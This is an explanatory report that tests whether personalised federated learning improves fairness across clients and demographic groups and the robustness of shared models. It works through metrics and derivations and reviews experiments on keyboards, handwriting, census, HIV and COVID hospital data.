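# Personalised Federated Learning, Fairness and Robustness: Whether One Improves the Others

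## What personalised federated learning is, and what fairness and robustness mean in it

Federated learning lets many parties train a machine-learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. The parties, called clients, may be phones, banks or hospitals, and a central server coordinates them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the best training data for a predictive keyboard is what people type, which includes private text such as passwords. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's and Apple's keyboards, fraud detection and medical imaging among the uses of federated learning.

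Personalised federated learning gives each client, or each group of similar clients, its own model that still draws on what the others learned. Researchers developed it mainly to raise accuracy. Some have since suggested that it also makes models fairer and more robust, and that these benefits may be connected. Whether they are right depends on which meanings of "fair" and "robust" are used, since both terms have several in this field.

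### One round of federated averaging

A model, for present purposes, is a long list of numbers $w$, its parameters. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. Suppose there are $K$ clients, client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples, and $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on that client's data. Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, looks for the single $w$ that minimises

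$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w).$$

A client with ten times the data therefore gets ten times the weight. One round of training goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model $w_t$.
2. Each of these clients splits its data into small batches and makes several passes over them. After every batch $b$ it shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w-\eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the shift.
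3. Each client sends its new parameters to the server. The data stay where they were.
4. The server takes the average of these parameters, weighted by how much data each client has. The result is $w_{t+1}$, and the next round starts from it.

Step 2 makes several passes because computing takes a phone little time compared with uploading. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a scheme that averages after every step. Step 1 helps the averaging work by giving every client the same starting point in each round. When the same researchers averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points, the result was bad, but when both models started from the same point, the average did better than either model on the full training set.

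### Why one model serves some clients badly

*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways clients' data can differ. Under covariate shift, the inputs differ but the same input always has the same right answer, as when two hospitals photograph the same disease with different scanners. Under concept shift, the same input has different right answers for different clients, as when two people finish the same half-typed sentence differently. A single large enough model could in principle handle both scanners, but it can't finish the same sentence differently for each person unless the input includes something that identifies who is typing.

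The cost shows up in a short calculation from Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*. In a simplified form, let $\theta_k$ be the parameters that would fit client $k$ perfectly, and let the loss be the squared distance $\frac12\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2$. If all clients count equally, the best single model is the mean $\bar\theta$, and the average loss that remains is

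$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\bar\theta-\theta_k\|^2.$$

This is half the variance of the clients' ideal parameters, and more data per client does not reduce it. A client loses almost nothing if its ideal parameters are near the mean, and more the further they are from it. Weighting by $n_k/n$ pulls the mean towards the clients with the most data, so a client with unusual ideal parameters and little data loses the most.

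Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users and compared it, for each user, with a local-only model, which the user trains alone. The local-only model was better for 7,377 users (9.22%). That share rose to 52.15% when the server combined updates by taking their median, a common protection against hostile clients, instead of their average. The median discounts outlying updates, including those from people who write unusually. The predictor was small (10 million parameters, right about 19% of the time), so these shares are a poor guide to current keyboards. On an image task with 100 simulated clients, where the data varied less, the local-only model beat plain federated averaging for only one client.

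### Four ways to personalise

The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which each client continues training the finished global model on its own data. With fine-tuning and two similar kinds of local adaptation, Yu and colleagues got the median-trained model to beat the local-only model for 80% of users. Fine-tuning can overfit, however. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on a client's own test data rose or held steady as fine-tuning continued, but accuracy on other clients' data fell, and lower learning rates did not prevent the drop. Training only the last layer first and then the whole network worked better. Fine-tuning is still hard to beat on a client's own data. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) fine-tunes a global model of its own design and reports higher accuracy than several more elaborate methods on CIFAR-100, a standard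 image dataset with 100 classes.

A client can also train its own model alongside the global one and pay a penalty for straying from it. In pFedMe, the method of Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, client $k$ chooses its parameters $\theta_k$ to minimise

$$F_k(\theta_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta_k-w\|^2,$$

where $w$ is the shared reference model. As the penalty weight $\lambda$ approaches zero, the client ends up with a local-only model; as it grows very large, with the reference model itself. A client with few or unreliable examples gains from a large $\lambda$, and one with plenty of good data from a small $\lambda$. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, put the same penalty around a global model that the clients train in the ordinary way, whereas in pFedMe the penalised losses also shape $w$.

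Other methods keep some of the network's layers on the client. In FedRep, from Collins and colleagues, the clients share the layers that turn an input into useful features, and each keeps its own "head", the final part that turns features into an answer. In every round, a client first updates its head with the shared layers fixed, then updates the shared layers and sends only those. For a linear model with $d$-dimensional inputs and $K$ clients, Collins and colleagues prove that each client needs on the order of $d/K+\log K$ examples, compared with $d$ for a client that trains alone. The proof assumes that a common set of features exists. In *FedBN*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead keep the batch-normalisation layers local, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard range. They were motivated by hospitals that treat similar cancers but whose machines produce images of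 different brightness and contrast. FedRep and FedBN use partial sharing, whereas fine-tuning, pFedMe and Ditto use full sharing, in which the clients exchange every parameter of the shared model.

Clustering gives one model to each group of similar clients. *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Yin and colleagues, 2020) presents a version called IFCA. The server keeps several models and sends them all to the clients. Each client picks the model with the lowest loss on its own data, trains it and reports its choice. The server then averages only among clients that made the same choice. IFCA doesn't need to be told which clients belong together, but it does need the number of groups. In an experiment in *Your Data, My Model* (2024), IFCA used two groups instead of five and did much worse than a method that doesn't need the number. A later variant, in *Communication-Efficient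 Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026), groups the clients by a measure of similarity before the first round.

All of these methods are still in use. *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) compares its method with FedRep, Ditto, fine-tuning and local-only training. *Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment* (2026) applies personalisation to language models such as LLaMA-3.2. Clients train LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and keep the rest of the model fixed.

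### The claim

*Federated Learning Challenges and Opportunities* (Ding, Tramel and colleagues, 2022), an outlook paper by researchers at Amazon's Alexa AI, suggests that personalisation also brings fairness and robustness. The suggestion takes up one paragraph of the third section, on personalisation, and has two parts.

Ding and colleagues base their fairness claim on cohorts, which are sets of users whose data are alike and differ from other users' data. They reason that if each cohort has its own model, the other cohorts may no longer bias that model systematically. They conclude that "better personalization can be associated with improved fairness (in a proper sense)", but don't say what the proper sense is. Their robustness claim is about the global model that personalised training produces, which "is expected to be more robust to the heterogeneity of particular clients". The reasoning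 seems to be that an unusual client's own model can capture its peculiarities, so they no longer have to distort the shared model.

No theorem or experiment supports either half of the proposed connection. Ding and colleagues present it as something that deserves further research, so it is fairer to treat it as a conjecture than as a finding, and to ask what would make it true.

Fairness here concerns the cohort's own model, while robustness concerns the shared one. Some personalisation methods therefore cannot improve robustness, whatever they do for the clients' own models. Fine-tuning begins after the global model is finished and leaves it unchanged. The basic form of Ditto trains its global model independently of the personal models. IFCA has no single global model to improve. Personalisation can make the shared model more robust only where it feeds back into the shared parameters during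 training, as it does in pFedMe, FedRep and FedBN.

### What "fair" can mean

The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven notions of fairness. Several concern who gets to take part in training and how the rewards are shared. Two bear directly on what a model does for people.

Performance uniformity is fairness between clients. Let $a_k$ be the accuracy that client $k$ gets on its own test data and $\bar a$ the mean over all clients. The usual measure is the standard deviation,

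$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2},$$

and lower is fairer. (In the Ditto paper, Li and colleagues define it with test loss in place of accuracy, and leave out the attackers when there are any.) The measure has an awkward property. Three clients with accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60% have a $\sigma$ of about 14 points. Bring all three to 70% and $\sigma$ is zero, although two of them are much worse off and the mean has dropped from 80% to 70%. For this reason researchers report the mean next to the spread, or look at the accuracy of the worst-off clients.

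Group fairness is about demographic groups, such as men and women, who may be spread over all the clients. Write $S$ for the group, $Y$ for the true outcome (1 if a borrower would repay) and $\hat Y$ for the model's decision (1 if it approves the loan). Of the definitions that Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, collect, two come up constantly. Demographic parity, which they call statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

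$$P(\hat Y=1\mid S=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid S=1).$$

Equalised odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

$$r_0(y)=r_1(y)\quad\text{for both } y=0 \text{ and } y=1,$$

where $r_s(y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,S=s)$ is the approval rate in group $s$ among people whose true outcome is $y$.

Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires this only when $y=1$, meaning among people who would repay. The fairness gap on any of these measures is the largest difference between groups, and a gap of zero is perfectly fair. A model can be fair on one measure and unfair on another. If 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply would repay, a model that predicts repayment without error has a gap of 20 percentage points on demographic parity and none on equalised odds.

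Perfect performance uniformity also doesn't guarantee group fairness. Suppose ten banks share a model that is right 85% of the time at each bank but rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men at all of them. Then $\sigma$ is zero despite the fairness gap. Salazar and colleagues note that averaging can make such a gap worse, because the clients with the most data carry the most weight and may not resemble the population as a whole. Researchers can measure the gap within one bank's customers (local group fairness) or over all the banks' customers together (global group fairness).

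### What "robust" can mean

Poisoning happens during training. A hostile client may corrupt its data, for example by flipping the labels, and then train as instructed, or it may ignore the instructions and send the server whatever update would do the most damage. According to Wang and colleagues, one client that can send arbitrary updates may be enough to ruin a model, while an attacker who can only corrupt data may need many clients. A client that might send anything, through malice or malfunction, is called Byzantine. The standard protection is robust aggregation, in which the server combines updates using a median, a trimmed mean or another rule that limits the influence of outliers. In the Ditto paper, Li and colleagues measure this kind of robustness as the mean accuracy on benign clients after training under attack.

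That score would not reveal a backdoor attack, in which the attacker also interferes with training but wants the model to work normally unless an input carries a certain trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. Average accuracy hardly changes, so one has to measure how often inputs with the trigger produce the answer the attacker wanted.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered when the model is used. The attacker takes a trained model and looks for a small change to an input, often one a person wouldn't notice, that makes the model's output wrong. This requires no interference with training, so a model can be vulnerable even if every participant in the federation was honest.

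Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. The difference comes from changes such as a hospital buying a new scanner or admitting different patients, not from an attacker. Wang and colleagues observe that testing a global model on clients that took no part in training already measures robustness to some shift.

Ding and colleagues describe robustness in terms of "the heterogeneity of particular clients". This is closest to robustness to distribution shift, though it could also mean that one unusual client can't disrupt training. It doesn't obviously cover attackers. Their paper mentions participants who tamper with training, but in its section on security, without linking them to personalisation. A year earlier, in the Ditto paper, Li and colleagues had used "robustness" to mean resistance to poisoning.

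### Eight versions of the claim

Each pairing of a fairness notion with a robustness notion gives a different claim to test. If personalisation improves both fairness and robustness, the following should hold better with personalisation than without it.

| Robustness to | With performance uniformity | With group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Honest clients keep high and similar accuracy although others send corrupt updates | Corrupt updates don't widen the gap between demographic groups |
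| Backdoors | The trigger fails on every client's model, and blocking it doesn't cost unusual clients their accuracy | The trigger fails for members of every group, and blocking it doesn't widen the gap between groups |
| Altered inputs | Small changes to inputs cost every client about the same accuracy, and little of it | Small changes to inputs don't raise one group's error rates more than another's |
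| Distribution shift | Clients that joined late, or whose data have changed, do about as well as the rest | The gap between groups stays small when the population changes |

Evidence for one cell may not apply to the next. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe EAB-FL, an attack in which hostile clients send updates designed to worsen the model's treatment of a chosen demographic group while preserving its overall usefulness. A defence could keep honest clients' mean accuracy high and still fail to stop this attack. In the cell for distribution shift and performance uniformity, however, the two properties are nearly the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness to shifts between users is a generalised kind of fairness, since both require the model to work for people unlike the average.

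Whether fine-tuning helps also depends on whose data the model is tested on. It can improve the worst-served clients' performance on their own data, which counts as fairness in the sense of uniformity. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, it made clients' models worse on other clients' data, and a hospital whose patients change next year will need a model that can handle data like that of other clients.

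## The case that separating cohorts makes models fairer

The fairness half of Ding and colleagues' conjecture starts from the influence that the largest data holders have on a shared model. If two cohorts need different parameters, most of the error falls on the smaller one. This can happen even when no label in the data is prejudiced. In *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning*, Galli, Jung and colleagues (2023) cite this imbalance as a major reason why a single model is less fair than separate ones, because its training data are "biased towards the majority group". Once a cohort has its own model, it no longer matters how much data the others hold.

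Training a shared model to minimise average loss favours the larger cohort. Suppose cohort A has nine tenths of the data and cohort B one tenth. Training stops when no small change in the parameters can lower the average loss. At that point, any small change that lowers B's loss must raise A's by one ninth as much.

### Estimating a mean

The simplest possible model is a single number. Suppose cohort A has 900 data points with a true mean of 0, and cohort B has 100 data points with a true mean of 1. The noise around each mean has variance 4, and the goal is to estimate each cohort's own mean.

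If the cohorts pool their data, the estimate is the average of all 1,000 points, about 0.1. Its expected squared error for a cohort is the squared distance from 0.1 to that cohort's true mean, plus the variance of the estimate, $4/1000=0.004$. This is $0.9^2+0.004=0.814$ for B and $0.1^2+0.004=0.014$ for A. If each cohort uses only its own data, the squared-distance term disappears, and B's error drops to $4/100=0.04$, about a twentieth of its pooled error.

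When A has 36 points and B has 4, the result reverses and pooling is better for B. The pooled estimate has an error of 0.91 for B, of which 0.81 comes from being pulled towards A. An estimate from B's own four points has an error of 1.0, all of it from noise.

| Points in A and B | A, pooled | A, alone | B, pooled | B, alone | B, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.814 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
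| 36 and 4 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.910 | 1.000 | 0.526 |

To find the break-even point, write $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the sample sizes, $N$ for their sum, $v$ for the noise variance and $\delta$ for the gap between the true means. B does better alone when

$$\frac{v}{n_B}<\left(\frac{n_A}{N}\right)^2\delta^2+\frac{v}{N}.$$

Subtracting $v/N$ from both sides and dividing by $(n_A/N)^2$ leaves

$$v\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)<\delta^2.$$

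The left side is the variance of the difference between the two cohorts' sample averages. So separation helps when the real gap between the cohorts is larger than the typical error in measuring it. If A has nine times as much data as B, B needs at least 5 data points for separation to help (the exact threshold is 4.4). If the gap were 0.1 instead of 1, B would need about 444.

Swapping A and B leaves the condition unchanged, so in this example separation helps both cohorts or neither. The amount they gain differs. With 1,000 data points between them, B gains 0.774 from separation, while A gains about 0.01 even though it is the majority and dominates the pooled model.

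That agreement can break down when a third client joins. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) treats federated learning as a game in which clients choose whom to pool with. In one example, the noise variance is 10, the clients' true means have variance 1, two clients have 5 points each and a third has 25. The small clients do best as a pair, with an expected error of 1.5, against 2 alone and 1.55 if all three pool. The large client does best by pooling with just one of them, with an expected error of 0.39, against 0.40 alone and 0.41 with both. When all clients are the same size, the paper finds a break-even point like the one above. Pooling then lowers everyone's expected error if each client has fewer points than the ratio of the noise variance to the variance between clients, which is 10 in this example.

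A similar result holds for a much wider class of models. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) measures heterogeneity as the average squared distance of clients' ideal parameters from their mean. Below a threshold of roughly one over the average number of data points per client, no method can improve on the worst-case rate of federated averaging, and above it none can improve on that of local-only training. The result ignores constant factors and assumes that clients have similar amounts of data and that losses are smooth and strongly convex, which rules out most neural networks.

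Those constants matter a good deal to a small cohort. The last column of the table shows B's error with the best weighted average of its own estimate and the pooled one. With four points, B should put 53% of the weight on the pooled estimate, which reduces its error to 0.53, far below its error with either estimate alone. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that in their model the best mixture always beats training alone. When the model is a single number, the penalty in Ditto produces such a mixture, and the best penalty weight λ is about 1.1 when B has four points and 0.04 when it has a hundred. But choosing λ well requires a rough estimate of the gap between the cohorts, which is hard to get from four noisy points.

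So the arithmetic supports complete separation only for cohorts with enough data. For the others it supports personalisation that keeps borrowing.

### Two models instead of one

Galli and colleagues tested the argument on group fairness. They compared one shared model with two, using a variant of the clustering method IFCA, while clients added random noise to their updates for privacy.

The first experiment simulated 1,000 users with ten data points each, 800 in a privileged majority and 200 in a minority. The model's task resembled deciding loan applications. The correct rule approved majority applications that scored above a cut-off and minority applications that scored below it. The second experiment used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, with 1,736 users who had upright images and a minority of 382 who had rotated ones. The model had to separate even-numbered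 character classes from odd-numbered ones, again with the labels reversed for the minority.

In both experiments, using two models produced smaller gaps than using one in demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity, at all four noise levels. Galli and colleagues show these fairness gaps in bar charts without giving exact values. On the simulated data, the gaps grew as the noise increased, which they suggest may be because noise weakens the minority's influence.

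Separation was likely to succeed in these experiments. Because the labels were reversed, a single model could classify both groups correctly only if it could distinguish them. Otherwise, anything it learned from one group would be wrong for the other. The cohorts also matched the demographic groups exactly, so sorting users by their data also sorted them by group. Most banks, by contrast, have both men and women as customers, so giving each bank its own model would still leave men and women sharing one. The minority's 200 simulated users also had 2,000 data points between them, well beyond what a simple classifier needs, whereas a separate model for each user would have had only ten.

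Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, come closer to the bank's situation. One of their datasets uses census records from the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, treating each as a client with people of both sexes. They tried clustering, fine-tuning and penalty methods, and found that personalisation can narrow the gap within clients' own populations even though nothing in the training aims at fairness. They suggest that this happens because collaboration gives a client more varied data than its own, and because on some tasks the changes that raise accuracy also narrow the gap. The first reason is an argument for sharing, however, since separating clients reduces the variety of data each one learns from. The benefit is also unreliable, because where the groups were unbalanced, with more White people than others in the data, clustering left larger local gaps than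 plain federated averaging.

Results from hospital records are also mixed. In a study that Salazar and colleagues summarise, personalised models were on average fairer to demographic groups than local-only ones. Fairness tended to improve at hospitals with serious bias, but it could get worse at hospitals with little bias of their own. This fits other evidence that bias can pass from one client to another, for instance between US states.

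### Who gains from adaptation

If the majority's weight in the shared model is the problem, the people least like the majority should gain most from a model of their own. The Reddit experiment by Yu and colleagues seems at first to support this. Before adaptation, 7,377 of the 79,097 users would have done better with a model trained only on their own data. Adapting the shared model to each user reduced that number to 28 and raised average accuracy by 2.32 percentage points.

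The largest gains, however, went to users with low accuracy, few words and small vocabularies. Yu and colleagues conjecture that these people write much like everyone else and that adaptation makes better use of the little data they have. Users whose posts were odd, for example because they kept repeating one phrase, gained less. The federated model already predicted their posts well, since repetitive text is easy to predict. Adaptation therefore did most for the worst-served users, who were not the most unusual ones.

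Yu and colleagues also retrained the federated model without the 7,377 users who had been better off training alone. Its mean accuracy on those users fell only from 20.30% to 20.08%, so their data had hardly influenced the shared model, as the majority argument predicts. But 20.30% was slightly above the mean for all users, 20.02%. Although these users would have done better alone, the shared model was about as accurate for them as for others, so it wasn't unfair to them by the standard of performance uniformity.

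The two standards can even move in opposite directions. Iacob, Gusmão and Lane (2023), in *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?*, asked whether a fairer single model would do instead of personalisation. Their main candidate was q-FFL, which minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k}{q+1}F_k(w)^{q+1},$$

where $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of the data. With $q=0$ this is the ordinary federated objective. As $q$ grows, clients with high losses count for more: a client whose loss is twice another's pulls on the model with an extra factor of $2^q$. This attacks the dominance of the majority directly, without separating anyone.

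On FEMNIST, with 350 writers as clients, q-FFL with $q$ set to 10 raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth from 35.7% to 42.1%, cut the standard deviation from about 21 points to 18, and raised the mean slightly. But the number of writers who would have done better training alone also rose, from 16 to 39, and to 56 with TERM, a related method. All of the writers who lost out under q-FFL could train good models by themselves. Iacob and colleagues think concentrating on high-loss clients hurt them.

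Local adaptation repaired this damage, reducing the number of writers better off alone from 39 to between 12 and 14. It did not help the model trained in the ordinary way, where 16 or 17 writers remained better off alone. On Reddit, q-FFL with a small $q$ made almost no difference (50 users better off alone, against 53 with federated averaging), while all three kinds of adaptation brought the number to zero. The drop to zero is less impressive than it looks, because few users had a good local model to begin with. The local-only models averaged 4.5% accuracy, against 18.6% for the federated one.

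Still, personalisation has an advantage over reweighting. A change to a single model can help one client at another's expense, and q-FFL settles such conflicts in favour of the client with the higher loss. Separate final models reduce these conflicts, and in the Ditto paper's own tests, Ditto evened out accuracy across clients more than TERM did.

### When a cohort is too small to separate

The break-even calculation suggests that dividing clients into groups could make accuracy less even if some groups end up short of data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, derive a general version of this trade-off. Suppose $J$ models serve $K$ clients, and each client uses whichever fits it best. With the best choice of models, the average excess loss is at most

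$$\frac{K-J}{K}H+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{Jd}{n}}\right),$$

where $H$ is the most that any client loses by using another's ideal model, $d$ measures the complexity of the model and $n$ is the average number of data points per client. Adding models shrinks the first term, the cost of sharing, and increases the second, the cost of having less data behind each model.

In some of their experiments, clustering made accuracy less even across clients. They report Jain's index, $(\sum_k a_k)^2/(K\sum_k a_k^2)$, which equals 1 when all $K$ clients have the same accuracy $a_k$. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, the index was 0.999 for federated averaging and 0.934 for IFCA. On FedISIC, a set of skin images, it was 0.945 for federated averaging and 0.873 for IFCA. Ditto and FedRep, which let every client keep learning from all the others, were close to federated averaging or slightly more even on most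 datasets. A shortage of data in some clusters would explain the difference, but poor assignment of clients to clusters could also produce it.

*HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) tested federated learning on small cohorts. The study used a survey of men who have sex with men in 13 European cities, treating each city as a client, to predict from questionnaire answers who should have priority for an HIV test. Each city had on average about 110 participants for training, around 19 of them HIV-positive. The study scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive participant above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Local-only models scored 0.565 and federated averaging scored 0.607, or 0.628 with a better learning rate. All three scores are weak, but the tuned federated model's lead over local-only training is larger than chance would explain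 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.085).

The shared model identified 54% of the HIV-positive participants in Brighton and 7% in Sofia. Much of that spread may be noise, since four of the 13 cities had fewer than ten positive participants in the test data, but disparities like this lead people to propose separate models. Rahman and colleagues tried about the lightest form of separation, in which every city keeps the shared model and sets only its own threshold for recommending a test. The gap between the best and worst city in the share of positives found grew from 47 points to 50, and the gap in false alarms grew from 22 to 33. Each threshold rested on between 4 and 34 positive cases, too few to estimate even a single number per city reliably. Rahman and colleagues didn't test a personalised model that borrows from other cities, such as Ditto, and the example of the means suggests that a small cohort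 has most to gain from that kind of model.

Separate models also use more computation, memory and communication, and many clients gain little from them. *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?* (Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık, 2026) compared six depths of personalisation, from keeping the global model to retraining all of it. The data were two standard image sets and a subset of heart recordings, divided among 20 clients in most of the runs. Each option's score was a measure of accuracy (macro-F1, which counts every class equally) minus its weighted resource use. Resource use was scaled for each client from 0 for the option that used the least to 1 for the option that used the most. At a moderate weight of 0.3, about half of the clients scored highest with the global model.

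They then compared simple policies with choosing the best depth for each client in hindsight. Using one well-chosen depth for every client fell short by 6.5% on average, using the global model by 28.2%, and using full personalisation by 409%. The last figure reflects the scoring more than the models, because the cost weights went up to 2, and at that weight full personalisation scores below zero even with perfect accuracy. But Ditto fell 10.1% short of the best choice even with a cost weight of zero, so personalising everything wasn't always best for accuracy either.

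Yüksel and colleagues measured whether gains in accuracy justified their cost, which can conflict with fairness. If a client's own model would raise its accuracy by ten points but carry a cost penalty of eleven, their score rates the global model as best for that client. An operator who followed that rule could leave a cohort badly served, and if its members use slow phones or are small clinics, the real cost of helping them may well be higher than average.

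## The case that training on varied clients makes the shared model more robust

Ding and colleagues also conjecture that the global model will withstand the peculiarities of individual clients. The best argument for this is that training averages many clients' updates, so no honest client can move the average very far, and a shortcut that works for only one client tends to get diluted. This supports training on many varied clients, whether or not anyone then personalises the model.

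### What averaging does

Suppose $K$ clients with equal weight send updates $u_1,\dots,u_K$ and the server applies their average. If client $k$ had sent $u_k'$ instead, the average would have changed by $(u_k'-u_k)/K$. If an honest client takes $S$ training steps with learning rate $\eta$, and no gradient is longer than $G$, its update is at most $\eta SG$ long and moves the shared model by at most $\eta SG/K$ in a round.

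Averaging also affects which patterns a model relies on. A hospital might use a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, and the machine might leave a mark in the corner of the image. A model trained only there can predict severe illness from the mark. If the same mark appears at other hospitals on mild and severe cases alike, relying on it raises their losses, and their updates push the model away from it. But the shared model can keep the shortcut if the mark never appears elsewhere, because the other hospitals' losses don't depend on it, and averaging preserves the shortcut if the mark goes with severe illness at every hospital.

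None of this restrains a client that ignores the training instructions. Say client $K$ wants the average to equal some vector $v$ of its choosing. It sends

$$u_K=Kv-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}u_k,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k=v.$$

Dividing by $K$ gives no protection, because the attacker can multiply its update by $K$ before sending it. An attacker who doesn't know the other updates can't make the average exactly $v$, but can still ruin the model by sending a large enough vector. The averaging argument therefore applies to unusual clients, and Byzantine clients need other defences.

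For honest clients, the squared-distance loss from the start of the report shows how much variety can help. Let the clients' ideal parameters be independent draws from a population with variance $\tau^2$, and let the shared model be the mean of $K$ of them. Its expected loss is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{2}\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\ \text{for a client that took part,}\qquad \frac{\tau^2}{2}\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)\ \text{for a new one.}$$

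A model trained on one client fits that client perfectly but has a loss of $\tau^2$ on a new one. Training on 20 clients reduces the loss on a new client to $0.525\tau^2$. Adding more clients cannot lower it below $0.5\tau^2$, because the new client still differs from the average. The first 20 clients therefore give 95% of the possible improvement, provided that they carry equal weight and are a fair sample of the population.

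### Twenty hospitals

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan et al., 2021) reports the best-known medical test of the idea, a model called EXAM that was trained across 20 institutions on four continents. EXAM uses a chest X-ray, vital signs, laboratory results and age to predict how much oxygen a patient in an emergency department will need 24 and 72 hours later. The institutions contributed 16,148 cases, and each set aside a fifth of its own for testing.

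For the 24-hour prediction, models trained at a single site had a mean AUROC of 0.795 on their own site's test cases and 0.667 on other sites' cases, which means they lost more than two fifths of their advantage over guessing (0.5). The federated model scored 0.920 across the sites. The 72-hour results were similar, with single-site models scoring 0.760 on their own site's cases and 0.669 on other sites' cases, and the federated model scoring 0.899.

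These figures don't show how well the federated model would work at a new hospital, because it was trained on cases from every site in the comparison, whereas each single-site model was trained only on its own site's cases. A fairer test would leave one hospital out, train on the other 19, and compare both kinds of model at the excluded hospital.

Dayan and colleagues tested EXAM at three hospitals that had taken no part in training. At the largest, Cooley Dickinson, with 840 patients, its 24-hour predictions scored 0.944 and its 72-hour predictions 0.924, slightly better than its average at the training sites. But all three hospitals are in Massachusetts and share an ethics board with five of the training hospitals, so they may also share equipment and treatment practices. There were also few severe cases. At Martha's Vineyard Hospital, EXAM caught every patient who was on a ventilator or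 dead within 24 hours, but there were only four. EXAM worked at these three hospitals, but no one ran the single-site models there, so the results don't show how much of its performance came from training on varied sites.

EXAM also weighted sites by size, and the paper's supplement lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site. The largest site therefore had 18.5% of the weight, instead of the 5% it would have had under equal weighting, and the largest three together had more than half. In the squared-distance example, an average with these weights evens out differences between sites about as well as an equal average of eight sites would.

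EXAM learned from the oxygen that patients received, as a stand-in for the oxygen they needed. Dayan and colleagues note that many patients received high-flow oxygen as a precaution early in the pandemic, and many of the hospitals may have shared this practice. Adding more hospitals that did the same would only have reinforced the resulting error.

A federated model may also do better simply because it has more data. Dayan and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between a site's size and how well its model did elsewhere (0.43 for 24-hour predictions, 0.62 for 72-hour ones), and concluded that size isn't the only factor. Later evidence suggests that a site's size strongly affects how much federation helps with its own patients. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated with local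 models at 21 Brazilian hospitals, using data from 17,022 patients. Federation raised the AUROC by an average of 0.060 for a small neural network but only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simple model that needs much less data. The substantial gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

A smaller study is better designed to test how a model performs at unseen hospitals. *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT* trained a model on scans from three hospitals in Hong Kong and tested it on four datasets from mainland China and Germany. It reports good generalisation, but with 132 patients across all seven centres, it mainly shows that the method can work.

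### New clients from the same population

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, give the difference between old and new clients a name and a way to measure it. They split the data twice. They first hold out some of the clients altogether, say 20%, and then hold out some of the data of each remaining client. This allows them to separate two quantities:

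- The **out-of-sample gap** is the extra loss on new data from clients that took part in training, compared with the data the model learned from.
- The **participation gap** is the further loss on clients that took no part, compared with new data from those that did.

In the squared-distance example, the participation gap is $\tau^2/K$, which is zero if all clients are alike and shrinks as more of them take part.

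Across six tasks, Yuan and colleagues found participation gaps, the differences in accuracy between new data from participating clients and data from other clients, of 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the federated model correctly classified 57.2% of new images from participating clients and 54.2% of images from the others. The out-of-sample gap, between training images and new images from the same clients, was much larger, since accuracy on the training images was 99.8%. The participation gaps were about as large when they pooled the data and trained centrally (4.3 points on CIFAR-100). So the benefit comes from the variety of the data, and federated learning helps to the extent that it brings in clients who would not have pooled theirs.

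They also separated variety from quantity, which the hospital studies did not. Using handwritten digits sorted by writer, they kept the total number of training examples the same and changed how many writers supplied them, from 5% of the writers giving 128 examples each to 80% giving eight each. Accuracy rose with the number of writers, both for those who took part and for those who didn't. This is the clearest evidence that varied clients make a shared model more robust.

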